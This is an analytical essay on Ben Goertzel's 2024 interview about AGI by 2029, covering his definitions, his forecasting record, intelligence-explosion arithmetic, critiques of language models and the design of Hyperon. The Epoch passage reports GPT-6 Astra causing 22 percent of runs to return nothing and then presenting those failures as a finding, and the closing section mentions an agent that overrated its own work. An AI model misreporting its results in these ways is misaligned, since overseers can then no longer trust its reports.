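# Ben Goertzel's 2024 Machine Learning Street Talk interview on superintelligence and AGI by 2029

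## The interview, the speaker and what he wants AGI for

*Ben Goertzel on "Superintelligence"* is a 97-minute interview released on 1 October 2024 by the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which Tim Scarfe runs and Keith Duggar regularly appears on. Goertzel trained as a mathematician and has worked on thinking machines since the 1980s. He heads SingularityNET, a network for running AI programs on many people's computers. In the interview he predicts that AI will reach human-level general intelligence by 2029, and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more generally intelligent than any person, could follow within a few years. No transcript was found, so this account of the episode relies on its published description, chapter list and references, and takes Goertzel's arguments from his interviews and writings elsewhere.

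The interview starts with timelines and within a minute turns to the limits of language models. These are neural networks, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn to predict text and that developers then tune for particular tasks. Most of the first half hour is about how well these models reason and what other methods might add. The longest chapter, thirteen minutes starting at 35:51, covers consciousness and wider states of experience. Regulation and alignment each take about ten minutes. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Hyperon, the AGI framework that Goertzel's teams are building, takes only five minutes. The last twenty minutes cover transhumanism, whether the money would be better spent on something else, and life after scarcity.

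### Goertzel's career and his stake in the outcome

*Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists a 1989 doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in Philadelphia, 16 books written, 11 edited and about 150 refereed papers. He was already writing AI programs as a student. He took the degree in mathematics because AI was then "career suicide", he said in *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, a May 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. In the late 1990s he had an AI company in New York, Webmind, whose staff included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

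Goertzel is best known for the term "artificial general intelligence". Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one, and that Legg suggested the term. In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he was less sure and thought it might have been Peter Voss, who also wrote for the book. He dates the book to 2005, and learned only afterwards that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article.

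Goertzel says that in those years, researchers at AI conferences discussed human-level machines only at the bar, along with reincarnation and backwards time travel. From 2006 he organised conferences devoted to human-level machines. He also co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI whose current version is Hyperon, and led the software team behind Sophia, Hanson Robotics' talking humanoid robot.

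Several of Goertzel's projects would benefit if more people came to share his views. SingularityNET launched a crypto token in 2017 and reserved some tokens to pay developers. In 2024 that token merged with two others into one called ASI, for artificial superintelligence. In a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira put the merged token's market value at $541 million. Goertzel said in the debate that a professional might pay $500 a month for an AI assistant from OpenBGI, his newest venture, and the system would convert the dollars into ASI tokens behind the scenes. Shapira also asked whether he would speed up or slow down everyone's AI research by the same factor. Goertzel chose to speed it up because he expects his own group to reach AGI first.

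That is a large interest, and it is worth keeping in mind when he argues that language models alone will not reach AGI or that AGI should have no central owner. It can't be the source of those beliefs, though, because by his own account he wanted AI spread over the internet with no controller as soon as the web appeared, some twenty years before he had a token to sell. But changing his mind would now be expensive for him, which is a reason to rely more on those of his arguments that an outsider can check.

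### What he means by AGI

Goertzel's plainest definition of AGI is in Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview recorded after OpenAI released GPT-5. He said there that AGI is the ability to generalise roughly as well as people can, to "make leaps beyond what you've been taught". He called this definition informal and also gave a mathematical one, in which general intelligence is the ability to achieve arbitrary computable goals in arbitrary computable environments ("computable" means, roughly, that a program could specify them). People score badly on that scale; Goertzel's example is that he could not run a maze in 750 dimensions. Generality is therefore a matter of degree. "Human-level" is one point on the scale, of interest mainly because humans are there, and superintelligence is far beyond it.

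Goertzel says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested another test for AGI: whether a system can do 95 percent of human jobs. Goertzel doesn't object to calling that AGI, but he considers it a different concept from his own. A similar practical test predates Goertzel's. Gubrud's article, as quoted in a Stack Exchange answer, described systems that could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that requires human thought.

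A system could be AGI by the economic definition but not by Goertzel's. Firms could give 95% of their desk jobs to a hypothetical system trained on the records of every office occupation. If a government then taxed a kind of asset that did not exist a year earlier, there would be no rulings, forms or precedents to follow. A good accountant would work out a sensible treatment from the purpose of the law, but the system would file the asset under the nearest old category until someone trained it on worked examples. Training it on another hundred occupations would not make it AGI in Goertzel's sense unless it also got better at cases outside all of them. Conversely, a bright twelve-year-old generalises well but could hold almost none of those jobs.

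In 2025 Goertzel told the Future of Life Institute that language models, with minor additions, could take over about 95 percent of jobs, because most paid work repeats something that somebody has already done and recorded on the internet. He called the number a "big hand wavy figure".

Which definition to use depends on the question. The economic one is more useful to someone worried about wages, since the office system would put people out of work whatever it was called. Goertzel's matters more for superintelligence, because an AI that redesigns itself has to solve problems whose answers nobody has written down. But his definition is much harder to test. For the economic one, it is possible to list jobs and try a system on them, though actual adoption is a poor guide. Goertzel cites an automated McDonald's drive-through that worked but that the company withdrew over organisational issues.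 There is no agreed way to count leaps beyond the training data, and as developers add more of what people have written to that data, it gets harder to tell whether a given answer went beyond it. This makes it harder to score any forecast that AGI in Goertzel's sense will arrive by a particular year.

### An end to ageing, death and scarcity

Goertzel is a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and his CV lists him as chairman of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. He dates his interest to about 1973, when he was a small boy in New Jersey and found *The Prometheus Project*, a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg. Feinberg expected machines smarter than people, molecule-by-molecule manufacturing and a cure for ageing within a few decades. He wanted the United Nations to help the whole world vote on what these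 technologies should be used for, with options such as mindless consumption or expanding human consciousness.

Goertzel's own list has changed little since. In TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, an interview from around the time of the episode, he hoped for an end to disease and involuntary death. People could still choose to die, but everyone would be free to regrow the body they had at twenty and keep it as long as they liked. He also hoped to end scarcity with a molecular assembler, a box delivered by drone to every back garden that would print any object on a spoken request, though he added that "you probably want some guard rails on there". He gave Shapira a darker motive as well, saying he has become somewhat convinced that beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that stops humanity from destroying itself.

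*The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), which Goertzel wrote with Gabriel Axel Montes, is about the wider states of consciousness, and the episode's references cite it for the long chapter on experience. Its subtitle promises a guide to a "technological and experiential singularity", so he expects change in what minds can feel as well as in what machines can do. The TechRadar interview describes a modest version, in which a partial merger with an AGI lets someone learn an instrument in half an hour instead of ten years. Calum Chace reports a more radical version in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, a summary of a podcast conversation from around 2023. Some people would fuse with a superhuman mind as fully as they could, others would stay broadly human without the aches and pains, and Goertzel sees nothing wrong with either choice.

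Goertzel told Digital Disruption that a person who went through the full merger would lose their human self and identity. He suggests that people might copy themselves, as programmers copy a code base, so that one copy stays human and the other merges. Whether that helps depends on an old question about personal identity, because the copy that stays human gets none of the benefit. The future he describes isn't perfect for those who stay human, who could still fall in love with someone who doesn't love them back. Many people may not want any of it. He says that most people in the parts of rural Ethiopia where he likes to travel are devout Orthodox Christians who don't believe an AGI will ever have a soul, however clever it gets.

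He is less careful about physical limits. When TechRadar's interviewer asked whether the Earth has the resources for all this, Goertzel answered that an AGI would know how to mine what people can't, and that moving data centres into space would solve the problem of finding water to cool them. Space is a poor place to cool a computer, since a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. He would presumably reply that a mind twice as clever as ours would find a way. Perhaps it would, but the same reply could be made to every practical objection to any plan, so it is hard to give it much weight.

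### Money for AGI or for hungry children

The episode's description mentions "concerns about resource allocation", and the chapter on them begins at 1:17:48. Its references include a study of malnutrition in Ethiopia and, fifteen seconds later, a paper on transhumanism by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They go with the familiar objection that children are going hungry now, people know how to feed them, and money spent on immortality and superintelligence isn't spent on feeding them.

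There is no written record of Goertzel's answer in the episode, but he has come close to the question elsewhere. He opened an AI office in Addis Ababa in 2013, and he raised the subject himself in a conversation with the Future of Life Institute. He said malnutrition stunts the brains of 60 percent of Ethiopian children, citing his office's experience rather than a survey. He argued that humanity is bad even at "relatively very simple things" such as sending food to small children. Later in the conversation, he said he gives a decent amount to poor people he meets in Africa, sends less once he is home near Seattle, and buys music keyboards with money that could have saved someone. He thought he would probably buy the food if the hungry child stood in front of him. He offered this as evidence that people's values, including his own, are inconsistent, not as a defence of AGI spending.

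A defence has to come from his other remarks. Chace reports his view that governments that found trillions after the 2008 financial crisis could find similar sums for AGI or for longer life. In a 2010 post that Shapira read back to him, Goertzel wrote that holding back beneficial AGI over speculative fears is "killing my grandma", since advanced AI would surely help to cure disease. He was arguing against delay for the sake of safety, but the same reasoning applies here. If AGI will end hunger and disease for everyone, each year of delay allows more deaths than a year of aid could prevent.

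That argument works only if the extra money brings AGI closer, and his case for this has weakened over time. In 2007 he was giving talks saying human-level AGI was ten years away "if we really, really try", and hardly anyone was trying. By 2026, he told Shapira, trillion-dollar companies were trying. Another million dollars for AGI now changes very little, while the same amount spent on food still feeds as many children as before. Goertzel could reply that the big companies are funding the wrong kind of AI and that his kind is still short of money. That may be true, but the argument then depends on his being right about the technology.

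The other weak point is who gets the benefits, as Goertzel openly admits. If food fails to reach children because institutions fail, whatever AGI produces will have to reach them through the same institutions. He told Digital Disruption that rich countries would probably vote themselves a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, once machines took the jobs. He doesn't expect this in sub-Saharan Africa, where governments don't have the money and foreign aid is shrinking. He hopes a superintelligence would later bypass the governments and deliver plenty straight to people's yards. He guesses the period in between could last weeks or years, though not decades, and the poorest could end up worse off during it than they are now. Early malnutrition does damage that later plenty can't fully undo, so for a child in Ethiopia today the answer to the objection depends largely on whether his dates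 are right.

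## The forecast of human-level AGI by 2029 and superintelligence soon after

Goertzel bases his dates on a four-step argument. By about 2029, an affordable computer will do as much processing as a human brain. Researchers will then find software that uses this power well enough to produce human-level AGI. That AGI will be able to do AI engineering, as people can, so it will build a better AI. The better AI will also be a better engineer, and the gains will compound until they lead to superintelligence. Goertzel takes the first two steps largely from the inventor Ray Kurzweil but disagrees with him about the last two.

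### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil began tracking the price of computation in the early 1980s to time the release of his own inventions. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that a constant dollar now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 18 months. The growth was smooth through war and peace, and as hardware moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. In 1999 he used the trend to predict human-level AI by 2029. He recalls that several hundred AI experts came to a Stanford conference on the prediction the next year, and that about 80 percent of them expected AGI to arrive but to take a century.

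Nobody knows exactly how much computing a brain does, but if computing power doubles every 18 months, even an estimate ten times too low would delay the point when computers match the brain by only about five years.

The software step has much less support. In SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Goertzel recalled teaching neural networks in the 1990s, when a network of 35 neurons took three or four hours to train on a good workstation. He told his students that faster hardware would let the same methods do what brains do. He was largely right, but it took more than twenty years instead of the five or ten he had expected. He also said in the interview that "nobody solidly knows" how to get from present AI to human-level AGI.

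When Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI by 2029, Goertzel answered that the curves already include human behaviour, since investors rush to fund a technology once it has been shown to work. That may explain why the price of computing falls so steadily, but not why a discovery in AI software should come at a predictable time. Companies can also use many chips together instead of waiting for one computer to match a brain, so 2029 is at best a rough estimate.

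Kurzweil puts the singularity, the point beyond which nobody can foresee what happens, in 2045. He expects that by then people will have merged with AI through tiny devices in the brain and expanded their intelligence a million-fold. Peter Diamandis asked him in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden leap, and he said no, only exponential growth. Goertzel says that when Kurzweil made the 2045 forecast, he told him it was too slow, because a human-level AGI would do the engineering itself and speed up progress. Their forecasts differ partly because they are dating different events. Putting devices in people's brains requires surgery and medical trials, while a program can rewrite its own code without either.

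Kurzweil's curve alone doesn't support Goertzel's forecast of superintelligence soon after human-level AGI, though he has sometimes talked as if it did. *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024) reported him as saying that one computer would match all of human society 10 or 15 years after one computer matches a brain. But matching eight billion brains takes 33 doublings, or about fifty years at the historical rate, and after fifteen years the computer would match about a thousand people.

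### From human level to superintelligence

Goertzel's forecast of superintelligence soon after human-level AGI depends on an intelligence explosion, in which each version of an AI builds a better one. He told Big Think that the idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first intelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, Goertzel told Koetsier that, unlike the first successful flying machine, the first human-level AGI could build its own successor, and do so faster than any rival human team.

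Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level AGI should be able to use its hardware 10 to 100 times more efficiently by rewriting its own software, and that within six to twelve months it would be well above human level. After another year or two, modest changes to existing chip factories might bring "another couple orders of magnitude", about 100-fold. The combined gain would be 1,000- to 10,000-fold within three years. On Kurzweil's curve, hardware alone would take 15 to 20 years from 2029 to deliver roughly the same gain, reaching it in the mid to late 2040s, while Goertzel expects it by about 2031.

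It is less clear what a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would achieve. An AGI could run a thousand copies of itself, or perhaps do a year's thinking in nine hours. A thousand good engineers who never sleep could get a great deal done. But Goertzel defines intelligence by how far a mind can go beyond what it has been taught, and a mind that can't make a particular leap may still be unable to make it when run a thousand times faster. He could answer that the AGI would use the extra computing for larger or better-designed minds. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much general intelligence a given amount of computing would produce.

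The gains might also run out, because an engineer can remove a given piece of waste only once. Goertzel's example of waste is the Linux operating system, which he thinks a super-AGI could make far more efficient. Suppose the first rewrite makes the AI ten times as efficient, and each later one brings half as many orders of magnitude as the one before, so the next two bring about 3.2-fold and 1.8-fold gains. The total approaches 100-fold but never passes it. If every rewrite instead brings a tenfold gain, growth continues until it reaches physical limits.

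Goertzel thinks physics allows intelligence far beyond the human level. He points out that a cheetah isn't the fastest possible runner, and that matter can process vastly more information than a brain does. He is probably right, but progress toward the physical limits could still be slow. His software estimate is more plausible for his own kind of AGI than for a language model. He told Koetsier that today's hardware and software suit neural networks well and other kinds of AI much less. If so, an AGI of one of those other kinds would have more inefficiency to remove.

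Experiments would also slow progress. Suppose an AI team spends nine months of the year thinking and writing code and three months waiting for test runs to finish. If the thinking and coding become a thousand times faster, a year's work still takes a little over three months, so the team is only about four times as fast. More efficient software would shorten the test runs, unless the AI used the savings to train bigger successors, as human developers have tended to do.

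Chips are harder to improve quickly. A wafer takes roughly three months to go through a modern factory, no matter who designed the chips, and a hundredfold gain in price-performance has historically taken about ten years. Specialised designs could deliver some of that gain soon, but getting all of it in a year or two without new factories would depend on many things going well.

Goertzel expects an AGI to be careful about upgrading itself, as he said he would be if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron. This caution is his only reason for allowing six to twelve months for the first stage instead of a week, and he doesn't mention the test runs.

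### His forecasting record

Goertzel has been putting dates on such forecasts for about twenty years. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". According to The New Atlantis (2009), he told that year's Singularity Summit that seven of the ten years were left.

| Date | Forecast | Implied years |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try" (title of a talk) | 2017 |
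| 2009 | Seven years left to a positive singularity, as reported by The New Atlantis | 2016 |
| July 2023 | Three to seven years, on SuperDataScience | 2026–2030 |
| Early 2024 | Three to eight years, to Koetsier | 2027–2032 |
| October 2024 | By 2029, on Machine Learning Street Talk | 2029 |
| 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032, to Shapira | 2027–2032 |

Goertzel's early forecasts were wrong if one ignores the condition attached to them. In the three years since his 2023 forecast, the middle of his range has stayed at about 2028 or 2029. If he always predicted AGI in five years, he would now be saying 2031.

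Goertzel defends the early forecasts by saying they depended on an effort that hardly anyone made before ChatGPT appeared. He stated this condition at the time, in the title of the talk, and the New Atlantis reporter noted in 2009 that the ten years had applied only "if we really tried".

In a 2010 blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel asked for $25 million over five years to pay for 33 people at about $130,000 a year each, plus hardware and an office. He thought $10 million might be enough outside the United States. He expected the project to produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly a small child's grasp of a virtual world, which he would then teach and build on. He said that he and his colleagues had already implemented perhaps 40 percent of the design, and that the rest was "very likely to work roughly as expected".

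Nobody gave Goertzel the $25 million on those terms, so the forecast was never tested and can be neither refuted nor counted in his favour.

The defence weakens the case for 2029, however. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that he could build a human-level thinking machine with the computers of the day, but the 2029 forecast relies on computers catching up with the brain in about that year. If AGI needs hardware that powerful, no amount of effort would have produced it by 2017. If it doesn't, Kurzweil's curve is poor evidence for 2029. Goertzel's best reply is that good software can make up for weak hardware and the reverse, so the curve shows when AGI becomes easy rather than when it becomes possible. But then the date depends mostly on the quality of the software, which nobody can plot in the same way.

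### The forecast at the end of 2026

Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space reported that co-founder Greg Brockman said AGI was here, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. His standard was an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, which is closer to the economic definition than to Goertzel's.

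Goertzel's argument depends on AI being able to do research unsupervised. In October, Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested something close to this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch counts anything short of 100 percent as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

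In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models again fell short of the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In October, Hong and colleagues had found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. Weak judgment is a problem for an intelligence explosion because an AI that designs its own successor must be able to tell which of two designs is better.

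These are a handful of tasks from one employer, and Epoch expects AI to pass more of them as it improves. By October, Epoch had dropped one charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that it will transform society as quickly. An AI might find a drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years unless someone reformed them. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. This argument is a good reply to Goertzel's hopes for a rapid end to disease and scarcity, and it also applies to his new chips, which have to be made in factories. It is weaker against an AI that rewrites its own code, since that needs no regulator's approval and no customers.

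Their other objection is more damaging to the forecast. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer, on which AI has improved very fast, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Making a program run faster is easy to check, because anyone can time it and confirm that the output hasn't changed, but designing a mind that generalises better is open-ended. So the 10- to 100-fold gain from software may be the easy part of Goertzel's forecast, and might even come before AGI, without leading to anything he would call superintelligence.

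Other forecasters have moved towards Goertzel's date, which most experts once thought about seventy years too early. By Shapira's account, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI around 2050 until ChatGPT appeared, then twice moved the date about a decade earlier, to the early 2030s or even close to 2029. He reads *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario, as putting the take-off between 2029 and 2031. Hong and colleagues report that Anson Ho at Epoch tried in February to hand his own job to AI, which failed every task, but he expects that to change by the end of the decade. These forecasters have all watched the same models improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. A forecasting site also has to define AGI by something it can score, so its date may not apply to the kind of AGI Goertzel means.

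## Why he thinks language models are not enough, and what Hyperon adds

Almost every serious AI product now combines a language model with other software, such as a search engine or a calculator. Goertzel accepts this but disagrees with OpenAI about which part should run the others. In November 2023, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, he described OpenAI's approach as a set of language models at the hub with specialised tools around them. He would instead put a store of structured knowledge at the hub and have language models feed it. He expects OpenAI's approach to stop short of human-level AGI, and thinks his own may get there faster than a system without language models. In 2026 he told Shapira that a language model is "an amazing knowledge oracle" for some other system to consult.

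In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel argued that language-model systems could not become AGIs with "realizable amounts of compute resources", though he doesn't rule it out in principle. He counted a system as a language-model system if the model did most of the thinking and coordinated the rest, even if it could call on a mathematics program. He called such systems "closed-scope". They cover more tasks than any one person can, but only tasks that people had already recorded on the internet when training ended.

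### The gaps he sees

In 2023 the most visible gap in language models was grounding, the connection between a system's words and the things they are about. One user asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists and got five that did not exist. Goertzel blamed the training, which rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, so it produces something plausible when it lacks the correct answer. Models could also explain a method correctly and then fail to carry it out. On one school competition problem, ChatGPT gave 5 as the greatest common divisor of some number and 18, although 5 does not divide 18.

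Goertzel acknowledged that a network trained only on the moves of Othello games had formed an internal map of the board. But the board is tiny and the games covered it thoroughly, while the written record of the real world is full of gaps, so he expected language models to form only a patchwork of partial maps of the world.

Many of these examples are now out of date, as he warned they would be. He expected fairly simple tricks to stop models even from inventing facts. One, which he described on The Jim Rutt Show, was to ask the same question in many different wordings and distrust any answer that kept changing. He thought this would improve products without bringing AGI closer, because people avoid such errors differently, by keeping track of which of their ideas came from the world and which they made up. That may be true, but if a model stops inventing facts, the difference in method matters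 only if it causes other failures.

Goertzel also told Shapira that language models are poor at remembering particular events, retaining facts long term and keeping track of long tasks. Companies work around this by storing notes outside the model and using software to retrieve them and add them to the model's input. He thinks this doesn't go far enough, because the model itself learns nothing.

Developers freeze a model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) after training and before release, whereas a brain keeps changing as it is used. The obstacle to making a model learn continuously is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material damages what it learned before. Goertzel blames backpropagation, the standard training method, which measures the error in a network's output and passes corrections back through every layer. He told UX Magazine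 that backpropagation has to adjust the whole network together, in large batches. He prefers predictive coding, in which each layer tries to predict the activity of its neighbour and corrects itself from its own local error. That could let a network learn while in use. Nobody had yet made predictive coding work at the scale of backpropagation, and by his account hardly anyone had tried.

This is probably his best complaint about present models, but it isn't an argument for Hyperon, because if predictive coding worked, a language model could keep learning while in use and remain the central component.

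The last gap is creativity. Goertzel told the Future of Life Institute that a model trained on all the music made before 1900 would never invent hip hop or progressive jazz. If asked to combine West African rhythm with Western classical music, he said, it would set a Bach fugue to an African beat. The example is a little unfair, because no single listener in 1900 could have invented hip hop either. Hip hop took decades of musicians hearing each other's work, as well as turntables and people who wanted to dance. A fairer test would let thousands of copies of the model make music, hear the reactions and learn from them, but learning would again be a problem because the model's weights are frozen.

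### What the results of 2026 do to the claim

Mathematics has been a better test of the claim about creativity than music could be. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) wrote that language models would struggle to produce groundbreaking theorems, partly because the models mostly recycle existing knowledge.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles two other central conjectures. The next month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random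 choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. So the AI results were not mostly lucky finds of some odd case that breaks a conjecture. The 2023 prediction looks wrong for mathematics, unless building on known methods counts as recycling, in which case most human mathematics is recycling too.

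Goertzel's answer to Shapira was that AI systems for mathematics and programming are already hybrids. They run a language model in a loop with a proof checker or a code interpreter, which supplies the grounding. That is true of many systems, but it fits these two results badly. OpenAI's models had the local smoothing proof a day before there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and three people checked the spanning-tree algorithm. A checker may have helped earlier, in the search or in training, but it can only reject bad proofs, so something else has to produce the good ones.

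The answer also supports the wrong claim. A language model that proposes ideas, with a checker attached, is the arrangement Goertzel expects to fall short. The hybrids show that language models need other parts, which few people deny, but they aren't evidence that something other than a language model has to be at the centre.

He could give a better reply. He told UX Magazine that the models' skill at programming surprised him less than their skill at ordinary language, because mathematics and code are formal and so suit computers. Success in those fields might not carry over to open-ended research, where models in Hong's November tests at Epoch reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts.

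ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what Goertzel means by general intelligence. It puts an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 30-point difference somewhat supports Goertzel's view, because it came from the software around the model. But scores rose from under 1 percent in eight months, using systems built around language models. Goertzel could say that developers had trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the test environments were no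 longer new to them, but outsiders can't check this.

A result that met Goertzel's own standards would refute his view of language models. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a 2026 post about getting AI agents to help build their successors, he lists what he would accept as real progress. A system's weakest abilities should improve along with its strongest, its gains should carry over to problems with a new structure, and it should learn faster, keep its old skills and need less human help. An agent run by a language model would refute him if it took a job unlike anything in its training, learned it over a year without its developer retraining it, and devised methods that its human colleagues adopted. He could still escape refutation by saying that the agent's memory had been its real centre, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to find the centre, perhaps by replacing each part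 with a simpler one and seeing which replacement hurt performance most.

### How Hyperon is supposed to think

Hyperon's central component is the Atomspace, a graph that holds everything the system knows. Its points and links are called Atoms. A link in an ordinary graph joins two points, but Goertzel and colleagues describe Atomspace links as able to join any number of points and also other links. The Atomspace can therefore store "Ann doubts that Bob owns a dog" as a link from Ann to the whole statement about Bob.

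Programs are Atoms too, written in MeTTa, a language the team designed that works mainly by matching patterns. One of the paper's examples stores the fact that Plato is human and the rule that humans are mortal. A query finds a rule and a fact that meets its condition, and returns the conclusion that Plato is mortal. Matching also runs backwards. Another program defines a frog as something that croaks and eats flies, states that frogs are green, and records that Fritz croaks and eats flies. It can confirm that Fritz is green, and it can also answer "Fritz" when asked what is green, although nobody wrote a search procedure.

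Because the rules are in the same graph as the facts, a MeTTa program can look up its own rules, delete them and write new ones. Nobody can edit a language model's weights in such a readable form. The drawback is that little in MeTTa is fixed. Adam Vandervorst, one of the paper's co-authors, describes a developer whose code broke when a change to the pattern matcher gave the comma a special meaning.

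Most knowledge is less certain than Plato's mortality. For this Hyperon has Probabilistic Logic Networks, which give each statement a strength, roughly a probability, and a measure of how much evidence is behind it. Suppose that 30 percent of the people in a town own a dog and 40 percent walk in the park every day. Among dog owners, 80 percent do. In the town's chess club, 90 percent of the members own a dog. How many members walk in the park every day? If A stands for club members, B for dog owners and C for daily walkers, the deduction rule is:

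s_AC = s_AB · s_BC + (1 − s_AB) · (s_C − s_B · s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

Here s_AB is the share of A that is also B, and s_B is the share of the whole town that is B. The first term covers the club members who own dogs and equals 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second covers the tenth of the club without dogs. Dog owners who walk daily make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent of the town. The other daily walkers, 16 percent of the town, must be among the 70 percent who have no dog, so about 23 percent of people without dogs walk daily. The second term is then 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.023, which brings the share of club members who walk daily to about 74 percent.

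The rule follows from ordinary probability theory if club membership makes no difference to walking, either among dog owners or among everyone else. If chess players tend to let the dog out in the garden instead, 74 percent is too high. Such errors can build up over a long chain of steps. A graph with millions of statements contains far more chains than any computer could follow, so the system also needs a way to choose which inferences to draw.

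Attention allocation is meant to help with that by treating importance as a kind of money. Atoms that prove useful gain importance and pass some of it to the Atoms they are linked to, and the system spends its time on the Atoms that have the most. Evolutionary program search generates many small programs, scores them on a task, and alters and combines the best to make the next generation.

The team calls the intended cooperation between these parts cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck, it passes the problem to another in a form the other can use. Suppose a Hyperon system ran a greenhouse where the tomatoes kept dying, and its logic could not find the cause. Attention might narrow the search to whatever changed shortly before the deaths. Evolutionary search could then test thousands of formulas against the sensor records and find that the deaths followed humid nights. A language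 model might supply a possible cause, such as a fungus that thrives in humidity. The logic could then work out what else should be true if the fungus were the cause, for instance that plants near the fan survive. Every result would go into the Atomspace for the other parts to use.

A language model that can write and run its own code could already do much of this, so Hyperon would have to do it better or retain what it learns for longer. The 2023 paper describes two large challenges: the graph has to grow to hold as much information as language models absorb, and the system has to avoid the brittleness of older logic-based AI, which often failed when a case didn't quite fit its hand-written rules.

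### What Hyperon has shown so far

For most of its history, Hyperon has been infrastructure. In 2023, a prototype of the distributed Atomspace held 300 million Atoms on five servers. In 2025, Goertzel told UX Magazine that his team had just got a fast compiler for MeTTa and could run programs on a billion nodes and links. When the ASI Alliance, the group behind the ASI token, announced a first alpha release for developers, he said there was still work to do.

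OmegaClaw, in 2026, was the first Hyperon system that an ordinary person could talk to. It is a version of OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a computer in a continuous loop. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, rewrote the core in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and gave it the Atomspace as a memory. Goertzel told Shapira that he got far more ability out of the agent than he thought he had put in, and that it remembers what it did and why. It also sometimes breaks its own code when editing it, so the team now has it try changes on a copy first. Goertzel admitted that the gains don't necessarily show up on benchmarks, but added that ChatGPT hadn't led the benchmarks either when it came out. That is fair, though ChatGPT soon had millions of users who found it useful, and OmegaClaw would need similar evidence of its usefulness.

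Instead, Goertzel offers mostly one story, told in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, about a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. Goertzel had used GPT-5.5 Pro and other language models to write a 30-page mathematical paper on when honesty benefits an intelligent agent. The agent objected that the main theorem assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. It cited an earlier session in which it had overrated itself and the mistake was exposed only because a colleague challenged it. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper to require regular audits, whether or not the agent has noticed a problem. He was impressed that the agent had connected abstract mathematics to its own past behaviour.

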